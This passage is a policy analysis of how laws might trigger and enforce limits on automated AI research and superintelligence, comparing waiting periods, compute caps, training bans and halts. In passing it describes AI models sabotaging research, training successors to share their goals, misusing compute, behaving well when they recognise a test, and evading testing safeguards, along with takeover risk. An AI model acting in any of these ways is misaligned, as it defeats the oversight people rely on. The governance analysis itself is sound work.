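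Reason argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement, when they announced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A court might be unsure whether METR's estimated doubling at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the clause also covers systems that "automate" research, and that word has no such qualifier. Depending on how a court read "automate", the bill might apply even to the assistant.

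The model clause is much narrower, but a company may already have met it too. Anthropic says it has reached its own threshold, which closely resembles the second half of the clause. A legislature that passed the clause now would probably ban at least one company's work immediately, so it should debate the measure on that basis, not as a precaution for later. The warning period may also have begun. If Anthropic's models crossed the line by 15 July, nearly five months had passed by early December. In the six-month case, general superiority would arrive in mid-January, before any legislature could act.

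Breadth tests can also be too inclusive. The Sanders–Casar summary defines superintelligence as matching or exceeding human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is far weaker than the definition in the introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence*. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that current models already meet the summary's definition.

### Progress without automated research

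A research trigger can also fail to apply when it should, because a company can reach general superiority with human researchers and more chips. In the example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows 9-fold a year without any acceleration, or 729-fold in three years. If that were enough to close a system's remaining gaps, the company might reach general superiority without ever doubling its pace. Even if it doubled its pace by buying chips faster, the clause would not apply, because automation has to account for a substantial part of the increase.

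A breadth test would cover this company, though perhaps too late. Scher and colleagues would limit inputs instead. Their treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Regulators would not need to detect any capability, because the limits apply whatever a system can do. The limits are also very strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum. The treaty would also restrict research on AI algorithms, because better algorithms would undermine the compute limits.

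### The burden on safety research

Research that makes AI safer uses many of the same skills as research that makes it more capable. A system that can design an experiment on whether people can supervise AI can also design one on how to train AI faster. A research trigger that stops the system therefore stops both kinds of research.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft from a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, makes this conflict explicit. It would criminalise intentional work towards AI systems that carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" with material autonomy. The covered activities include developing evaluation methods and designing feedback or self-correction mechanisms, both central to safety work. The draft has no exemption for safety research, and the maximum penalty is life imprisonment.

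Anthropic's April 2026 safety project, in which Claude agents designed every experiment, would probably have been illegal under this draft if the company had run it in Britain. The draft treats a system as autonomous if it materially influences the research design without a person approving each material stage in advance. The agents' work appears to fit that description, even though people chose the research question.

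Such a rule could also prolong a ban that lasts, as the Statement's does, until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely. If human researchers would need eight years to reach that point, and AI could make the work twice as fast, a ban that covered automated safety research would last four years longer than one that allowed it.

But a general exemption would be easy to abuse. A company could describe work on better training data as a way to make its model more honest, and perhaps sincerely believe it. It would be safer for the regulator to license individual safety projects, limit their computing power, and require companies to get its consent before using the results in a more capable model. Some useful safety work would still stop, because testing a safety method often requires the strongest available model.

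One advantage of the British draft over a capability threshold is that a prosecutor does not have to measure what a system can do, because the draft prohibits working towards automated research whether or not the work succeeds. This shortens the detection delay but extends the ban to even weaker systems. The draft also lets companies have one researcher approve hundreds of AI proposals a day.

### Public support

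No one has shown that the public supports a research trigger as strongly as it supports a ban on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported similar support for the American bill.

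But Common Dreams published its result on 10 September, and the sponsors did not unveil the bill until 23 September, according to Roll Call, so voters could not have known the exact wording of the precursor clause. Sanders and Casar's official summary leaves out the precursor traits, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that the bill could ban a system that was weak at most tasks. If the first company to face the ban had a system that plainly wasn't superintelligent, it could say with some justification that the public had been misled.

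Other polls suggest that a more candid case for a research trigger might succeed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want AI to stay under human control, and a law that keeps people in charge of AI research would directly serve that preference. An immediate halt might be less popular, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

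A narrow trigger may also be harder to justify internationally. Roussel and colleagues modelled two rival states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Pausing becomes rational for both when the perceived harm from losing control is large enough compared with the advantage of winning. A research trigger would start the pause while the best system still has obvious weaknesses, when a government may find the danger hard to believe.

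### Where supporters of a ban stand

Several supporters accept or prefer a narrow trigger. Khanna's planned bill would target recursive self-improvement. According to Stan, Khanna based it on talks with safety organisations including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though this does not mean they endorse it. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Reason reports that he has since called for a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, partly because it might attract Republican votes. A short bill on one activity is easier to pass than the original, which would also create a new government department.

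This focus also has support inside the companies. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a ban, but they wanted the means to slow automated research in particular.

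Others define the target by breadth, as the Statement does. Roussel and colleagues, who include people from the Future of Life Institute, define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all economically relevant domains". They call this the least controversial definition, which is probably why it appeals to campaigners. Bannon and Rice can both oppose a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly everything without agreeing on how AI research works. The Statement does not rule out an earlier trigger, so its signatories might accept one if they came to believe the final stage would be fast.

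Scher and colleagues combine the two positions. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but they want to halt progress before anyone builds a system that could automate AI research. They are prepared for the halt to last decades, so they would worry much less about a ban that begins 53 months early than about one that begins a month late.

ControlAI instead uses a test based on power. Its founder, Miotti (2026), describes superintelligent systems in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* as able to overpower countries' national security institutions. The British draft accordingly defines a superintelligent system as one that can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. That definition might cover the generalist but probably not the specialist, which is why the draft needs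 its separate ban on automated research.

The draft is unlikely to become law. Private members' bills, which individual legislators introduce without government sponsorship, very rarely do, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The British government will not support this bill but is considering narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

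Some people who take superintelligence seriously have not endorsed either kind of ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the issue but wanted "a more measured approach". In an interview with Field and colleagues, one researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The description fits both triggers, and it is a reason to use one if lawmakers do not trust companies or regulators to exercise judgement under pressure.

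### When each choice is reasonable

A research trigger alone is reasonable if lawmakers expect general superiority to follow automated research within about one to three years and have a regulator that can act within a few months. They must also accept that the trigger may ban some companies' current work. If they expect a gap of six months or less, they should put most of their effort into shortening the delays, or limit computing power without waiting for any capability threshold.

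A breadth test alone makes sense for lawmakers who expect the last gaps in AI's abilities to take five years or more to close, but they should set the threshold well below general superiority. A threshold of 80 tasks out of 100 would leave time to act and spare many useful systems, while one of 95 would take effect too late however slowly AI improved.

Most legislatures do not know which of these situations they are in, so they would do better with a rule that applies when a system meets either test. This rule gives as much warning as the research trigger and also covers the generalist. But it keeps every false alarm from the research trigger, so it is reasonable only if meeting the research test alone leads at first to something milder than a full ban.

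## Deciding what the trigger sets off

The consequences of meeting the research test could range from compulsory reports to a halt on all work at the frontier.

| Consequence | What it stops | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Only secrecy | Reports that conflict with the company's computing records |
| Outside evaluation | Nothing, unless the evaluator can block a model | Missing records, or staff who may not speak to the evaluator |
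| Waiting period | Use of a new model for AI research, for a fixed time | Research sessions that use a model too early |
| Ban on use in AI research | Use of any model above a set level for AI research | Research sessions that use a banned model |
| Ban on training stronger systems | Large training runs | Heavy use of chips that no approved job explains |
| General halt | All work on making models more capable | Chips doing anything except serving customers |

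The stricter measures depend on the milder ones. A regulator could not police a ban on training, for example, without reports and inspectors.

### Disclosure and outside evaluation

Disclosure is a small burden on a company, so a law can require it well before any threshold is crossed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who started it and which data it used. About every two weeks, the company would publish how it had divided its computing power (in their example, 64 per cent to capabilities research and 19 per cent to serving customers). It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen want these reports to carry legal liability, as financial filings do, because executives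 might otherwise mislead the public.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to report on risk as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require frontier AI companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to publicly disclose serious incidents. The reports would therefore cover models that nobody outside the company can buy.

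*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, an April 2025 paper by Clymer and colleagues, recommends that companies quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from automated research. It recommends three other safeguards for companies whose AI does much of the research. These companies should still understand how their systems are trained and tested, even when AI does that work. They should be able to detect AI agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. They should also have security strong enough to prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models and code once rapid self-improvement becomes possible. Adopting these safeguards would do little harm to a company that met the trigger through a measurement error, but it would also barely slow a real acceleration.

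Outside evaluation gives a regulator evidence beyond what the company reports. Amodei would require companies to embed outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The government or licensed testers would also examine each frontier model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or further training.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei's September essay, in which Anthropic volunteered to take part, had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that those supervisors are there because the government requires them. Karpf also argued that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff they check will eventually apply to join them, and thought the arrangement would resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. A legal requirement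 would answer much of this objection, but not the point about pay.

Governments have also asked for outside testing. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warned that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The appeal began with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the launch notice, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission. The leaders called for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Lawmakers who require testing must also decide what happens to a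 model that fails.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay also proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes AI's role in AI research as a spectrum. At one end, models do routine work such as writing code to filter data. At the other, which Amodei calls "full RSI", each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. To keep companies away from that extreme, the law would impose a waiting period after each significantly more capable model, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". During that time the company could not use the model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

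Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. It calls this an experiment and exempts safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). It may lengthen the wait later (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

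A waiting period suits a trigger that may go off by mistake, because it restricts companies little if AI isn't improving quickly. If a company finishes one new model a year, a 90-day wait still leaves it about nine months to use each model for research before the next one is finished. If it finishes one every month, it is always working with a model about three generations old. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, makes this point about a longer waiting period, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly have little reason to oppose such a rule, since they expect it to have little effect.

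The rule is hard to draft because a company may produce many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes starting the waiting period when the company files a hash of the model with an auditor. A hash is a short code that identifies the model's exact contents, so the company could not later pass off a newer version as the one it had filed. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, an auditor could let the company use one named version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

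The same proposal covers a model family once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. The regulator would compare each version with that same earlier model, so a company couldn't avoid the wait by making ten small improvements instead of one large one.

### Six generations with a wait

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that after six more generations of Claude, the company could no longer stop its AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while waiting 90 days for each would add 540 days, or about a year and a half.

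Both figures assume that all progress stops during the wait, which Häggström calls optimistic. In practice the company would carry on with its previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the time lost in each generation is:

added time = wait × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose each generation takes 90 days without a wait and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. (Generations don't get shorter, because the problems also get harder.) During a 90-day wait, the old model does what the new one would have done in 60 days, so the company loses 30 days. The table shows the total for six generations, which would take 540 days without waits.

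| What happens during the wait | Six 14-day waits | Six 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 84 days | 540 days |
| Old model continues, new one 3 times as fast | 56 days | 360 days |
| Old model continues, new one 1.5 times as fast | 28 days | 180 days |

In the last row, Anthropic's wait makes the whole sequence about 5 per cent longer, and the 90-day wait makes it a third longer.

More detailed models produce similar estimates. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because the AI already in use is only slightly behind the new one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation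 of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stressed that both estimates were very uncertain.

These delays fall well short of what Amodei hoped to gain. The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (Amodei, 2026). In the table, only the 90-day wait adds as much as a year, and only if work stops completely or nearly every new model triples the speed of research.

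Besides causing delay, a waiting period gives people time to examine a model before it can influence its successor, for example by sabotaging research or training the next model to share its goals. Anthropic's 14-day wait is long enough for a basic check, since it contains ten working days, as long as METR had to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. METR's deeper investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's pace had doubled, took 11 weeks. That would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one.

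Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei's reason for not waiting longer alone is competition, which is also the best argument for a law, because it would bind Anthropic's American rivals too.

### The charge of regulatory capture

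David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Some critics had already treated Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy. Scientific American noted that the company called for a pause in June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Karpf, who believes that Amodei's concern is sincere, argued that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic.

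The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would mostly add costs for its competitors. But a waiting period would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would slow whichever company is ahead the most. The plan would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which makes it less likely to shut out small newcomers. A legislature can reduce the remaining risk by having its own regulator decide how long the waiting period lasts and which models it covers.

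### Keeping AI out of AI research

A ban on using AI for AI research would go further than a wait, because it would have no fixed end. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, came close to asking for one in its 28 September response to the heads of state, *We must pressure AI companies*. In it, Brakel (2026) said that countries should press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers had worked out how to make it safe, and credited the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, with urging the same thing. He also warned governments against shielding the companies from lawsuits.

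"Limit" could mean anything from a modest cap to a complete ban, so a drafter has to choose. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes one option, a freeze that bars companies from using models above a set capability level for AI research. A freeze set at the level of an ordinary coding tool would leave today's programming help in place. It would become stricter over time, because the best models would move further above the permitted level.

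Another option is to limit the computing power companies may devote to the research. In the post introducing their proposal, Larsen and Dean estimated that capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They thought this was probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. A cap takes effect immediately, whereas the effect of a wait or freeze grows as new models improve on old ones. In their comparison, elifland and romeo slightly favour caps, but conclude that using both would be best if it were politically feasible.

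All these rules require regulators to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, which would be hard. The AI Futures Project suggests making the distinction matter less by requiring a company to devote perhaps 25 per cent of its computing power to safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. The company could still disguise capabilities work as safety work, but it would be paying for research that its competitors could use for free. But a company might keep its best methods out of these experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the safety work less useful.

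### Stopping training or halting everything

A ban on training stronger systems may achieve little if research continues. When a company delays a training run, its researchers keep improving the algorithms, and the next run benefits from what they learn. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though that figure is probably slightly too low. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up of unused progress a "software overhang". It could cause a sudden leap in capabilities when training resumes, and spies could steal the improvements in the meantime.

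Amodei's last principle is a conditional version of this ban. The law would block companies from training or using models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power used for research, which would also slow algorithmic progress.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deals with the overhang by restricting research as well as training. It limits the size of training runs and prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Scher and colleagues argue for such strict limits largely because AI might automate its own development, and they fear that little time would remain once that began. Because the treaty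 bans the dangerous research itself, inspectors would not have to work out how much of it AI had done. But research is harder to detect than a large training run, since a few people can make progress on an algorithm with a small number of chips.

A general halt stops everything that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project's simplest version would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. An auditor could check this more easily than a partial limit, because any other use would be a breach. Companies would keep their revenue and people would keep today's AI. Some progress would continue, since people could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies might generate training data in advance. The project saw this halt as a stopgap until governments could enforce measures that allowed training again.

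Lifland now favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause, and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that halting progress only to resume in a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development, but complains that nobody has settled how this would work.

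### Matching the measure to the evidence

The error in measuring the pace of AI progress is a good reason to escalate the response in stages. A rule that applies at a measured speed-up of 1.3 catches nearly every real doubling, but half the time the harmless coding assistant from the earlier comparison also triggers it. That is far too many false alarms if the trigger imposes a halt, but a waiting period would do much less damage. If the assistant makes research 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, a 90-day wait sets its developer back by at most 21 days per generation.

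A statute could therefore require every frontier company to make disclosures and undergo outside evaluation, and impose a 90-day wait when the measured speed-up reaches 1.3. At a speed-up of 2, or when AI could complete half the regulator's reference projects, the company would also have to keep its capabilities research below a fixed share of its computing power. Training of stronger systems would stop when a system beat people at 80 of the 100 tasks in the breadth test. On the earlier figures, this schedule would not leave enough time if AI became generally superior to people within six months of automating research. A legislature that takes that possibility seriously should let the regulator order a temporary halt as soon as a company meets the research test, and accept that some of these halts will be mistakes.

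### Why internal use is hard to police

A breach of a waiting period is harder to detect than a violation in a released product. Inspectors can buy a released product and test it, and customers may complain if it does something illegal. A breach of a waiting period happens inside the company, on the same chips as lawful work, and the only sign may be a log entry showing which model answered a researcher's question.

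The regulator therefore has to account for nearly all the company's computing power, even under a rule that never mentions chips. Lifland's November post on disclosure explains that auditors must check that the work they can see is what the company says it is, and that there is no other work they can't see. They also have to watch the company's customers. A company could easily avoid a waiting period that covered only its own models running on its own chips. It might get a contractor to use the new model through the public service, do AI research with it and send back the results, or it might rent a newer model from a competitor.

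Small accounting errors could hide a lot of research. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error in a company's accounts to about 6 per cent, even if the company was trying to cheat. If that meant 6 per cent of its chips went unmonitored, those chips could be enough to run an automated workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a leading company in 2027 could run 200,000 copies of an automated researcher on 5 per cent of its computing power. Having few chips left for experiments would slow the hidden workforce down, but it could still write code and plan tests for the company's human researchers.

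People may be a better source of evidence than chips. Hundreds of employees would probably know if a company routinely used a banned model, and the AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower interviews, together with harsh penalties, might be enough to verify some rules. Employee testimony becomes less reliable as research becomes more automated, because fewer people need to know what the AI is doing. A law should therefore require companies to keep complete records of their AI agents' work and treat missing records as a breach.

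### Rivals abroad

A national law can bind every company in one country, but not their foreign competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs" in "multiple countries".

How much a country can slow down on its own without falling behind depends on the size of its lead. The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and algorithms, so China would slow down too. Scher and colleagues estimated about six months. In the last row of the table of waits, six 90-day waits add 180 days of delay, which would use up most or all of a six-month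 lead but only half of a one-year lead. Six 14-day waits add less than a month, so competition with China is a weak argument against Anthropic's version.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States' lead in months matters less than its computing power, which is about nine times China's. As AI takes over research, more chips mean more automated researchers and more experiments, so an American company that had slowed down could later speed up again. The advantage would shrink if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. Advocates of racing also tend to overlook the risk of theft. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so China might obtain a superhuman system soon after an American company built one.

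An international agreement could provide years of extra time instead of months. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* wanted tools that would make such an agreement possible. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, the signatories warned that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They feared that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. The letter did not specify which restrictions the tools should enforce.

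The AI Futures Project's plan of the same month, *AI 2040: Plan A*, gives more detail. It describes an agreement between the United States, China and other countries to slow AI development everywhere. All AI research would become public, which would make cheating easier to spot and remove much of the advantage of secret capabilities work. Countries would modify AI chips to run existing models but not train new ones. Idle computing power would build up during a long slowdown and could allow a very fast acceleration if the agreement collapsed. The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter countries from breaking away and using their idle chips.

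Much of the technology for checking such an agreement does not exist yet. Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware verification now to make a later deal between China and the United States possible. Until the technology exists, verification would depend on inspectors having access to data centres, which rival governments may refuse, or on shutting down most of the chips, which would be very costly.

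### What would lift the measure

A waiting period ends by itself, but every stricter measure needs a condition for lifting it. The law should lift the measure when the danger has fallen, whether or not the company still meets the trigger. Lifting it when the company no longer meets the trigger would work badly for both parts of the model clause. A company that can automate AI research will not lose that ability, so a ban based on the ability would last forever. If a ban based on the pace of progress worked, the pace would fall below double, the ban would end, and the company could speed up until the ban began again.

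Most proposals give general conditions for resuming development. The Future of Life Institute would wait until the safety research is done, and Christiano until alignment and security are in a much better place. Scher and colleagues would wait until development can proceed without the main catastrophic risks. Someone still has to decide when these conditions have been met. Scientists might disagree for decades about whether superintelligence is safe, while a government under pressure from China might declare the research finished within months.

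The AI Futures Project has proposed a numerical limit. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the company could continue only while the estimate stayed below a ceiling, such as 1 per cent a month. If three companies each ran a risk of 1 per cent a month for 17 months, the total chance of disaster would be about 40 per cent. The project calls the ceiling "enormously high" and points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It chose the figure as an example of what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China, so an international agreement could set a much lower ceiling. The estimates would also depend on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try hard to influence.

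A narrower condition would be easier to test. The regulator could plant sabotage in the work of a company's AI agents and see whether the company's monitoring caught it. If the monitoring caught all 300 attempts, the regulator could be about 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind. This would not prove the system safe, since a capable model might invent a method the regulator had not thought of, or behave well because it recognised the test. But it would give the company a definite goal and produce a result that outsiders could check.

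Companies can meet such a condition only if they can still study their strongest models, so licensed safety projects should continue under every measure short of an emergency shutdown.

The regulator should lift a ban in steps, because companies can keep adding chips and improving algorithms during the ban. Suppose a company triples both its stock of chips and the efficiency of its algorithms during a one-year ban on training. Its first training run afterwards could use nine times the effective compute of its last one. If the law instead allowed a threefold increase, and another only after outside evaluation, evaluators would see an intermediate model before the company reached the full ninefold increase.

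The law also needs a default for when nobody makes a decision. A restriction based only on the research test should expire after, say, a year unless the regulator renews it with new evidence, because the original finding may have been a false alarm. Once a system also meets the breadth test, the restriction should stay in force until the company satisfies the safety condition.
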